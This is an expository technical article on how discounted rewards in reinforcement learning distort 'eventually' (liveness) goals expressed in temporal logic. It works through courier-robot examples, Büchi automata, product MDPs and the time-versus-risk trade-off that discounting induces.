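# How discounting adds urgency to liveness goals when they are turned into rewards

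## Liveness goals, deadlines and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. The person who sets the task often has a requirement in mind, such as "deliver the package" or "keep patrolling the building", rather than numbers. Computer scientists who verify programs have a precise language for such requirements, and since the mid-2010s researchers have looked for ways to turn requirements written in it into rewards automatically. One difficulty is that many requirements have no deadline and are met if something happens eventually, while discounting, the usual way of adding up rewards, gives an early reward more weight than a late one.

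A courier robot is instructed to deliver a package eventually, and it can take either of two roads from the depot to the customer. The short road takes 2 steps and runs along a ravine, where the robot falls in and stays on one trip in ten. The long road takes 10 steps and always reaches the customer. The instruction sets no deadline, so the long road is better because the package is certain to arrive, compared with a 90% chance on the short road. Discounted reward can still make the short road the better choice. Stating exactly when this is a mistake requires definitions of the robot's world, the instruction and the reward.

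### The robot's world

The standard model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$ and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The courier's MDP has 13 states: the depot, one point halfway along the short road, nine points along the long road, the customer's door and the bottom of the ravine. The robot has a real choice only at the depot. From the halfway point of the short road, it reaches the door with probability 0.9 and the ravine with probability 0.1. Every action at the door or in the ravine leaves it where it is.

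A run is an infinite sequence $s_0a_0s_1a_1\ldots$ of states and actions. If a run finishes after a few steps, its final state repeats forever. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. It may randomise, and it is called positional if it depends only on the current state. Together, a policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities give each finite run a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these determine the probabilities of sets of infinite runs. The satisfaction probability of $\pi$ for a requirement $\varphi$ is the probability that a run under $\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$. For "the package arrives eventually", it is 0.9 on the short road, 1 on the long road, and 0.95 for a robot that tosses a fair coin at the depot to choose between them.

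*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses these definitions and adds the assumption that the agent knows the states and actions but not $P$. The agent therefore has to learn about the ravine by driving past it, in a simulator or in the real world.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on infinite runs differ in how an observer could find out that a run violates them. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the distinction between safety and liveness while extending Robert Floyd's proof method to programs with several concurrent processes. Floyd had devised the method for programs that do one job and stop, and had used it to prove that they can stop only with a correct result and that they do stop. Few concurrent programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport generalised the first property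 to safety and the second to liveness. He later described safety as concerning what the program is allowed to do, and liveness as concerning what it must eventually do.

The exact definitions came later. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. Here $S^\omega$ is the set of all infinite sequences of states, $S^*$ is the set of finite ones, and $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of a sequence $\sigma$.

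- $P$ is a safety property if every $\sigma \notin P$ has some finite beginning $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta \notin P$ for all $\beta \in S^\omega$.
- $P$ is a liveness property if for every $\alpha \in S^*$ there is some $\beta \in S^\omega$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$.

A violation of a safety property always happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because any finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, states that a finite stretch of behaviour can always falsify a safety property but never a liveness property. "Never enter the ravine" is a safety property. "The package arrives eventually" is a liveness property, since any finite sequence of states can be extended so that the package reaches the customer's door.

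A liveness property therefore contains no safety constraint. Suppose that a liveness property $P$ implied some safety property $Q$, so that $P \subseteq Q$, and that $Q$ excluded some sequence $\sigma$. Because $Q$ is a safety property, some finite beginning of $\sigma$ has no continuation in $Q$. That beginning then has no continuation in $P$ either, which contradicts the definition of liveness, so $Q$ cannot exclude any sequence. Alpern and Schneider explain informally that a finite beginning beyond repair would itself be a "bad thing", and a liveness property can only prescribe good things.

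For the courier, "deliver eventually" permits any damage that doesn't prevent the delivery. If the robot knocks down a fence or a pedestrian and then reaches the customer, that run satisfies the instruction as fully as a run without the collision. Ruling out such runs requires a safety property. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adds one for a warehouse robot, which must eventually reach its target and always avoid obstacles. Such combinations are normal. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

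They also proved that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "never enter the ravine" is the intersection of "never enter the ravine, or end up at the depot for good" and "never enter the ravine, or end up at the door for good". Each of these is a liveness property, because whatever the robot has done so far, it could still satisfy either one by ending up in the right place. But it cannot end up in both places for good, so the only way to satisfy both is to stay out of the ravine. A list of liveness goals can therefore forbid a finite behaviour even though no single liveness goal does. The logician Gordon Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because of this theorem.

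### What a deadline changes

Now suppose that the package must arrive within $k$ steps. This sounds like a stricter version of the same goal, but it is a safety property. If a run violates it, the violation is complete after $k$ steps: the robot has made its $k$ moves, the door is not among the states so far, and nothing that happens afterwards can mend that. For the same reason the requirement is no longer a liveness property. (The only property of both kinds, Alpern and Schneider note, is the trivial one that contains every sequence.)

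"Eventually" is the union of all these deadlines, since the package arrives eventually if and only if it arrives within some finite number of steps. Each deadline is a safety property, but their union is not. A sequence in which the robot sits at the depot forever violates "eventually", but no finite part of the sequence proves the violation.

Deadlines also change which road is right. For any deadline $k$ from 2 to 9, the short road meets it with probability 0.9 and the long road with probability 0. From $k = 10$ onwards, the short road's probability is still 0.9, but the long road's is 1. A robot that maximises its chance of meeting a nine-step deadline therefore takes the short road along the ravine to satisfy a safety property. "Safety" here refers to when violations become visible, not to avoiding harm.

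*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) formalizes this shift from liveness to safety for real-time systems, whose correctness depends on when things happen. People who worked on these systems had repeatedly noticed that the standard classification did not fit. The requirement that every request eventually receives a response is a textbook liveness property, but with a time limit on the response it has many characteristics of safety. The full argument is in Henzinger's thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), where every observation of the system carries a time stamp. Suppose state $b$ must follow every occurrence of state $a$ within time $\delta$. If the system is observed in $a$ at time 0 and next in $a$ at time $\delta + 1$, no later observation can satisfy the requirement, because the deadline for the first $a$ has passed without $b$.

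The argument holds only if time advances. If the clock could stand still, with $a$ at time 0, again at time 0, and so on forever, the deadline would never come, and every finite beginning of the sequence would still have an acceptable continuation. Henzinger therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition $\Phi$, the set of sequences that can occur. A property is live relative to $\Phi$ if every finite beginning of a sequence in $\Phi$ has a continuation in $\Phi$ that satisfies the property. It is safe relative to $\Phi$ if every sequence in $\Phi$ that violates it has a finite beginning with no such continuation. Bounded response is safe relative to the condition that time advances. In an MDP, the number of steps serves as the clock and increases by one at every transition, so "within $k$ steps" is a safety property without any extra condition.

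Relative liveness also explains why the robot must avoid the ravine even though the instruction does not mention it. "Eventually" passes the test for liveness because, in some sequences of states, the robot falls into the ravine and later appears at the door. The courier's MDP cannot produce any such sequence. Relative to that environment, the goal is therefore no longer a liveness goal, and it includes staying out of the ravine until the package has arrived. A collision with the pedestrian leaves delivery possible, so the goal does not rule it out. A pure liveness goal rules out exactly those accidents that would make it impossible to reach.

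### Temporal logic and Büchi automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for requirements like these. Its formulas start from labels on states, say $d$ for "at the customer's door" and $h$ for "in the ravine", and combine them with the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" and with two operators about time. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") means that $\varphi$ holds one step later. $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ at every point before it. The operators that people actually write are abbreviations:

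- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", is short for $\mathit{true}\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi$.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

The courier's instruction is $\mathsf{F}d$, and "never enter the ravine" is $\mathsf{G}\neg h$. Deadlines can be expressed without a new operator. For example, "within 2 steps" is $d \vee \mathsf{X}(d \vee \mathsf{X}d)$, and longer deadlines repeat this nesting. Combining $\mathsf{F}$ and $\mathsf{G}$ gives two more useful forms. $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ means that at every point of the run the robot will visit the door again, so it is there infinitely often, which would suit a courier with a regular round. $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$ means that from some point on the robot stays at the door.

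$\mathsf{F}d$, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$ are all absolute liveness properties, a strong form of liveness whose definition Alpern and Schneider credit to A. P. Sistla. A liveness property is absolute if adding any finite sequence to the front of a satisfying run produces a run that still satisfies it. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give $a \vee \mathsf{F}b$ as a liveness property that is not absolute. A run may satisfy it only because $a$ holds at the first step, and adding a new first step can make the run violate it.

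To check a formula along a run, a computer uses an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the labels of the run one step at a time. The runs are infinite, so the automaton cannot announce a verdict at the end. A Büchi automaton instead has some transitions marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The omega-regular objectives are the requirements that some Büchi automaton can check in this way, and they include everything expressible in LTL. Two states are enough for $\mathsf{F}d$:

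| Automaton state | Label it reads | Next automaton state | Accepting transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | not $d$ | waiting | no |
| waiting | $d$ | done | no |
| done | anything | done | yes |

If the robot never reaches the door, the automaton stays in "waiting" and never takes an accepting transition. Once the robot reaches the door, however late, the automaton moves to "done" and takes accepting transitions forever. For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, one state is enough, with a transition back to itself that is accepting exactly when the label is $d$.

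The product MDP combines the environment and the automaton into one system whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which an action $a$ leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, where $q'$ is the state the automaton moves to from $q$ on reading the label of $s$. The courier starts in (depot, waiting). If it takes the long road, it reaches (door, waiting) after ten steps and (door, done) one step later, and it stays there. If it ends up in the ravine, it stays in (ravine, waiting).

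The second component serves as memory. Suppose the robot could drive home after a delivery. It would pass through the depot both before and after the delivery, and the right action might differ between the two visits. Both visits are the same state in the original MDP, but in the product they are (depot, waiting) and (depot, done). A positional policy on the product thus corresponds to a policy on the original MDP that uses a little memory of the past, and this much memory is enough to be optimal for omega-regular objectives on finite MDPs.

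The product also reduces a question about infinite behaviour to one about reaching certain states. An end component is a part of an MDP in which the agent can stay for ever and can get from any state to any other. Hahn and colleagues explain that the highest possible satisfaction probability is the highest probability of entering an end component that contains an accepting transition and staying there. For the courier, the only such component is (door, done).

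Deterministic Büchi automata, which have a single possible move for each label, cannot check some requirements, such as $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$. A nondeterministic automaton can check $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$ by guessing when $d$ will start to hold permanently. In the product, the agent has to make that guess as part of its action, without knowing the future, and with an unsuitable automaton the best satisfaction probability in the product is lower than the true one. Researchers therefore use automata that are "good for MDPs", for which these two probabilities are equal in every MDP. Every omega-regular objective has such an automaton.

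### Rewards and faithful translations

A reward function assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to every transition, so that a run yields a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ The discounted return of the run is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of this sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the second transition contributes 0.9 and the same reward on the tenth contributes about 0.39.

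The main reasons for discounting are mathematical. An infinite run can contain infinitely many rewards, whose plain sum may be infinite, and two infinite sums do not tell the agent which policy is better. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the discounted sum never exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $r_{\max}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. The second reason is convergence. Many algorithms keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the return obtainable from each state and repeatedly replace it by

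$$\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The formula multiplies the old estimates by $\gamma$, so if they are wrong by at most $x$, the new ones are wrong by at most $\gamma x$. With repeated updates, the errors shrink toward zero from any starting point. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from samples when $P$ is unknown, relies on the same contraction. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that discounted returns vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so small errors in those probabilities cause only small errors in the values. They also note that some algorithms have a bound, known in advance, on the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy.

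These benefits shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Reducing the worst-case error to a hundredth of its initial value takes 44 rounds of updates at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Kazemi and colleagues report that, in practice, raising $\gamma$ until the future counts almost fully slows convergence and may cause instability.

The main alternative is the limit-average reward, the long-run reward per step:

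$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Bigr].$$

(The definition uses the lower limit because an arbitrary policy's average reward may never converge.) Rewards in a finite initial period don't affect the limit average. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has a limit-average reward of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 per step from the start. A single reward, however large, also adds nothing to the limit average. Average-reward learning lacks the contraction that discounting provides, and its convergence depends on the structure of the MDP. The usual guarantees require that the agent can get from every state to every other, which it can't do in any world with a ravine like the courier's.

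With either way of adding up rewards, the rewards may depend on the past through a finite memory. A reward machine is an automaton like the one for $\mathsf{F}d$ that outputs a reward at each transition. Some tasks need this memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place and coming back, where the same stretch of road deserves a different reward on the way out than on the way back.

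A translation takes a requirement $\varphi$ and returns a reward specification $\varphi'$. It is faithful, or optimality-preserving, if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues put this as a condition on sets of optimal policies. The translation may use the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels and $\varphi$ itself, and for every possible $P$ the resulting MDP $\mathcal{M}$ must satisfy

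$$\Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\mathcal{M},\varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\mathcal{M},\varphi).$$

The inclusion runs in one direction only, so a faithful reward can single out the fastest of several equally reliable policies, but it cannot prefer a faster policy to a more reliable one. The demanding part is that the inclusion must hold for every $P$, which is required because the agent does not know $P$ when learning starts. A reward that works in one MDP, with numbers chosen to suit its transition probabilities, meets a much weaker standard.

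Whoever writes the courier's reward may know from the map that the short road passes a ravine, but not how often robots fall in. If the long road never fails, it is the only optimal choice for $\mathsf{F}d$ whether robots fall on one trip in ten or one in a million, so a faithful reward has to make the robot take it in both cases. If the long road were the more dangerous of the two, the same reward would have to send the robot along the short one.

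## Reaching a goal once: discounting as a random deadline

The simplest way to turn "the package arrives eventually" into reward is to pay 1 for the first arrival and nothing for anything else. Let $T$ be the number of steps that the robot needs to reach the door, with $T = \infty$ if it never gets there. The reward comes when the automaton moves from "waiting" to "done", which happens on the robot's first step after its arrival, so it carries the weight $\gamma^T$. (Paying on the arriving step itself would give $\gamma^{T-1}$. That multiplies the value of every policy by the same $1/\gamma$ and changes no choice.) A run that never arrives earns nothing, which fits the convention $\gamma^\infty = 0$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

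$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P_\pi(T=t)\,\gamma^t .$$

Without the factor $\gamma^t$, this sum would be the satisfaction probability $P_\pi(T<\infty)$. The factor can make the short road through the ravine the better choice for the courier. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short road has value $0.9 \times 0.9^2 = 0.729$ and the long road has value $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.882 and 0.904, so the long road is better.

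### A clock that can stop at any step

Suppose that a clock runs alongside the robot. Before every step it stops with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the robot is doing, and when it stops, the run is over. Let $G$ be the number of steps that the clock allows. The robot gets at least $t$ steps if the clock keeps going $t$ times in a row, so $P(G \ge t) = \gamma^t$. Because the clock is independent of the robot's moves,

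$$P_\pi(T \le G) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P_\pi(T=t)\,P(G \ge t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T].$$

The discounted value equals the probability of reaching the goal before a random deadline. The deadline averages $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999.

The same value is also a weighted average over all fixed deadlines:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k\,P_\pi(T \le k).$$

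Each term contains the probability of arriving within $k$ steps, and "arrive within $k$ steps" is a safety property. Discounting therefore replaces the liveness goal with a mixture of safety properties, with most of the weight on short deadlines if $\gamma$ is small. For the courier at $\gamma = 0.9$, deadlines from 2 to 9 steps favour the short road and have a total weight of 0.46. Longer deadlines favour the long road by a much smaller margin and have a total weight of 0.35.

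Control theorists have used this reading for a long time. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, study systems that must reach a target before they hit a "cemetery" set, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision. They add a discount factor to the reward for reaching the target, introduce an independent geometric clock, and find that the agent now maximises the probability of reaching the target before both the cemetery and the clock's end. (They write that the target must come strictly before the clock's end. With their own distribution for the clock, an arrival on its last step counts too.)

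The identity holds for any bounded reward, not only for a single reward at a goal. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, take it from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs and give real examples of random deadlines, such as someone shutting the robot down or the weather ruining its engine. They warn that $\gamma$ is the same for all states and actions, so it describes such interruptions badly if they depend on where the robot is or what it does. The ravine is a danger that depends on location, so it belongs in the transition probabilities. The robot can avoid the ravine by taking the other road, but it can reduce the risk from the random deadline only by reaching the goal sooner. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the two hazards separately, with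 a geometric horizon set by $\gamma$ and a survival probability for each pair of state and action.

*Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013) converts a problem that ends with probability $p$ after each step into a discounted problem with factor $1-p$, and converts discounted problems into randomly ending ones. An agent's calculations are therefore the same whether the random deadline is real or the designer chose $\gamma$ to make an algorithm converge.

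The chosen $\gamma$ can imply a lifetime far from any plausible one. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance per step that the process ends. It rejects the view that discounting merely keeps sums finite, because that view doesn't explain what the discount factor means. Its example is a plant with one control step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.999998$. A factor of 0.99 would give the plant a one-in-five chance of breaking down on its first day.

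### The exchange rate between time and risk

A second pair of roads shows how much danger the imaginary clock can justify. The safe road takes 20 steps and always leads to the door. The risky road takes 5 steps and leads there with probability $p$; otherwise the robot is lost for good. The safe road is worth $\gamma^{20}$ and the risky one $p\gamma^5$, so the agent takes the risk if

$$p > \gamma^{15}.$$

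| $\gamma$ | Value of the safe road | Agent takes the risky road if $p$ exceeds | Failure probability it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.206 | 79.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 14.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 1.5% |

For $\mathsf{F}d$, the safe road is the only right choice whenever $p < 1$. But at $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent will accept almost a four-in-five chance of losing the package to arrive 15 steps earlier.

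If the risky road saves $d$ steps, the agent accepts any failure probability below $1-\gamma^d$. Let $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. Expanding the power gives

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^d = d\varepsilon - \frac{d(d-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 + \cdots \approx d\varepsilon \quad\text{when } d\varepsilon \text{ is small,}$$

so each step saved buys roughly $1-\gamma$ of extra failure probability. The clock explains why. Every step on the road brings a chance $\varepsilon$ that the run stops before the delivery, and the agent will trade that hazard for any smaller one, without regard to the fact that a fall into the ravine is real and the clock may not be.

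For 15 steps, the approximation gives 1.5% at $\gamma = 0.999$, which is right to one decimal place, and 15% at 0.99, where the exact figure is 14.0%. At 0.9 it gives 150%, which is impossible for a probability. For large savings, it is easier to count how many times the threshold for $p$ halves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it halves with every 69 steps saved, so the agent would accept a 50% chance of failure if success meant the package arrived 69 steps earlier. If the slower road succeeds only with probability $q$, the condition becomes $p > q\gamma^d$, and the exchange rate applies to the ratio $p/q$.

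With a constant $\gamma$, this rate is the same at every distance. Saving 15 steps justifies a 14.0% risk at $\gamma = 0.99$ whether the roads take 5 and 20 steps or 1,005 and 1,020. If the rate at which the process ends is unknown, the agent still accepts some risk to save time, but less when the goal is farther away. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) models this unknown ending rate with a gamma distribution and obtains the survival probability $(1+t/\beta)^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distribution's parameters. This is hyperbolic discounting. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, which give an average ending rate of 0.01 per step, the accepted risk is 12.5% for the near pair of roads and 1.3% for the distant pair, because a process that has already lasted a thousand steps probably has a low ending rate.

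The trade between speed and reliability disappears when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. From a given start, the policy either arrives after some number of steps $N$ and earns $\gamma^N$, or never arrives and earns 0, so any arrival beats none. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, rely on this to train a backup policy that steers a simulated quadrotor back to a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. A first safe arrival after $N$ steps earns $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. They conclude that the agent prefers safe arrival to failure, and sooner safe arrivals to later ones. This is correct for the deterministic dynamics they assume. If the dynamics are random, a policy that often arrives quickly but sometimes fails can earn more on average than one that always arrives slowly.

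### Larger rewards and penalties for failure

Increasing the reward for delivery does not make the robot less willing to gamble. If the reward for reaching the door is $K$ instead of 1, the safe road is worth $K\gamma^{20}$ and the risky one $Kp\gamma^5$. The factor $K$ cancels when the two are compared, so the threshold for $p$ remains $\gamma^{15}$.

Paying the robot a little for every step on which it has not yet delivered doesn't slow it down either. Suppose it earns $c$ per step until delivery, and goes on earning it if it lies in the ravine. Its expected return is

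$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \Bigl(1-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T].$$

When $c < 1-\gamma$, the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$ is positive and the agent makes the same choices as before. When $c > 1-\gamma$, the factor is negative and the agent prefers never to deliver. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the sign changes when $c$ is one hundredth of the delivery reward per step. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a similar reversal without discounting, in which adding 1 to the reward at every step turned a policy that maximised the chance of reaching the target into one that avoided it for as long as possible.

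A penalty for failure does change the threshold. Suppose the robot loses $C$ if it falls, and that this happens at step 5 of the risky road, when a successful robot would have arrived. The risky road is now worth $\gamma^5\,[\,p-(1-p)C\,]$, and the agent takes it if

$$p > \frac{\gamma^{15}+C}{1+C}.$$

With $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold rises from 0.860 to about 0.987, but it never reaches 1, however large $C$ is. The agent accepts a failure probability of up to $(1-\gamma^{15})/(1+C)$, which is 14.0% without the penalty, 1.3% for $C = 10$, and 0.14% for $C = 100$. If the risky road fails on one trip in ten thousand, the agent avoids it at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if $C$ is at least about 1,400, and the designer can't work out that number without knowing the failure rate.

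A very large penalty causes a different mistake. Suppose the risky road is the only one, with $p = 0.9$. The instruction "deliver eventually" requires the robot to take it, since a 90% chance of delivery is better than none. But with $C = 10$, the trip is worth $\gamma^5(0.9-1) = -0.1\gamma^5$, while waiting at the depot forever is worth 0, so the robot never leaves. The same happens for any $C$ above 9. A penalty chosen to keep the robot off a slightly dangerous road in one environment can therefore stop it from delivering at all in another.

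Without discounting, and if every run ends either at the target or in failure, a penalty for failure doesn't change which policy is best. The expected reward is $P-C(1-P) = (1+C)P-C$, where $P$ is the probability of reaching the target and $C$ is the penalty, and it is largest where $P$ is largest. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the size of the penalty makes no difference to the objective here. The penalty in the two-road example therefore only offsets a distortion that discounting introduced, and it does so incompletely.

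The size of a penalty can strongly affect how a trained controller behaves. Yun and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with a low and a high penalty for leaving a safe region, on tasks where the path to follow deliberately leads out of that region. In a lane-keeping task, a simulated vehicle stayed safe in 1.8% of test episodes with the low penalty and in all of them with the high one, but its typical sideways distance from the path rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. For a quadrotor, the share of safe episodes rose from 47.3% to 99.9%. The agents traded safety against accuracy rather than against time, so the figures don't measure the effect of discounting, but they do show that agents will incur a penalty to follow the path more closely when the penalty is low.

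### Harm that arrives late

The calculation with $C$ assumed that the penalty follows the failure at once. Suppose instead that the fallen robot lies in the ravine for $D$ steps before its battery leaks into a stream, and that the penalty comes only then. Discounting reduces it to $C\gamma^D$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{\gamma^{15}+C\gamma^D}{1+C\gamma^D}.$$

With $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 200 steps, the penalty counts as much as an immediate penalty of 1.34, and the agent accepts a failure probability of 6.0% instead of the 1.3% it accepts when the full penalty is immediate. With a delay of 500 steps, it accepts 13.1%, close to the 14.0% it accepts with no penalty at all. If discounting is treated as a random deadline, the run will probably have stopped before the penalty arrives. When damage is slow to appear, discounting therefore makes a fast, dangerous route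 more appealing, both because it preserves most of the value of early delivery and because it removes most of the penalty for the later harm.

Whether late harm should count for less depends on the harm. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that discounting is natural in systems engineering because a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. That is reasonable for software that someone will probably revise before the bug appears. But a polluted stream is as bad in 500 steps as it is now, so a designer would have to multiply the penalty by $\gamma^{-D}$, where $D$ is the delay in steps, to cancel the discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 500$ the multiplier is about 152, and it is correct only if the delay is known in advance.

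### Uncertain arrival times

Discounting also affects choices between routes that are equally certain to deliver. Suppose one road always takes 20 steps and the other crosses a drawbridge. With the bridge down, the trip takes 5 steps, and with the bridge up it takes 35. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 20 steps on either road. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the drawbridge road is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(0.9^5+0.9^{35}\bigr) = 0.308,$$

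against $0.9^{20} = 0.122$ for the predictable road. The agent values the gamble as much as a certain arrival shortly after step 11.

This is because $\gamma^T$ is a convex function of $T$, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Arriving at step 5 instead of step 20 raises the value by 0.47, while arriving at step 35 lowers it by only 0.10. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[T]}$ for every distribution of arrival times with a finite mean, and the inequality is strict unless the arrival time is certain. Raising $\gamma$ weakens the preference without removing it. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$ the two roads are worth 0.827 and 0.818.

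An agent with discounted reward therefore doesn't just minimise the expected travel time. If a raised bridge meant 65 steps instead of 35, the average would be 35 steps, yet at $\gamma = 0.9$ the drawbridge road would still be worth 0.296, more than twice as much as the predictable one. If a raised bridge meant that the package never arrived, the value would be 0.295, so the agent hardly distinguishes arrival after 65 steps from the loss of the package. The risky road from the two-road example is a similar gamble, with arrival either at step 5 or at $T = \infty$, so the agent's tolerance for failure is the extreme case of its tolerance for delay.

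Economists call a fixed prize with a random date a time lottery. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) points out that under expected discounted utility, the standard economic model of choices over time and risk, people must be risk seeking over time lotteries, so they like a random date at least as much as a certain date equal to its average. In the paper's experiment, which used real incentives, almost all subjects violated this prediction.

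Changing the discount function doesn't easily fix the model. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, within a very broad class of models, even one violation is incompatible with stochastic impatience. This is roughly a preference for pairing the larger of two prizes with the earlier of two dates when chance decides which pair you get. They propose two alternatives. One keeps stochastic impatience but relaxes the independence axiom across periods, and the other gives up stochastic impatience and generalises expected discounted utility. The independence axiom says that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them.

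Their subjects chose for themselves, and a designer need not give a courier robot the same preferences. For $\mathsf{F}d$, both bridge routes are optimal because both satisfy the goal with probability 1. But a designer who discounts to encourage quick deliveries also makes the robot prefer unpredictable delivery times, which few customers waiting at home would want.

### Letting the discount factor tend to 1

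In a given finite MDP, all these distortions of the original goal fade as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Let $V_\gamma = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$ be the best discounted value and $R = \max_\pi P_\pi(T<\infty)$ the best probability of ever reaching the goal. Then $V_\gamma$ tends to $R$ as $\gamma \to 1$.

The proof needs a bound from each side. Since $\gamma^T$ is at most 1 when $T$ is finite and 0 when it is infinite, every policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T] \le P_\pi(T<\infty) \le R$, and therefore $V_\gamma \le R$. For the other direction, take a policy $\pi^*$ that reaches the goal with probability $R$, and any number of steps $N$. Counting only the runs that arrive within $N$ steps, each of which is worth at least $\gamma^N$, gives

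$$V_\gamma \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\gamma^T] \;\ge\; \gamma^N P_{\pi^*}(T \le N).$$

As $\gamma$ tends to 1 with $N$ fixed, the right-hand side tends to $P_{\pi^*}(T \le N)$, which approaches $R$ as $N$ grows. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, $V_\gamma$ exceeds $R - \varepsilon$ once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prove the same result for a different purpose. They want agents to avoid unnecessary disruptions, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, and they measure a disruption by how much harder it makes other states to reach. Their measure of reachability is $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the state in question. The sensitivity to time is useful here because their measure of disruption registers only irreversible changes when $\gamma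 = 1$, but also registers changes that take time to undo when $\gamma < 1$. Their proof assumes that the limit exists, which it does because $\gamma^N$ never decreases as $\gamma$ rises, so neither does the maximum, which can't exceed 1.

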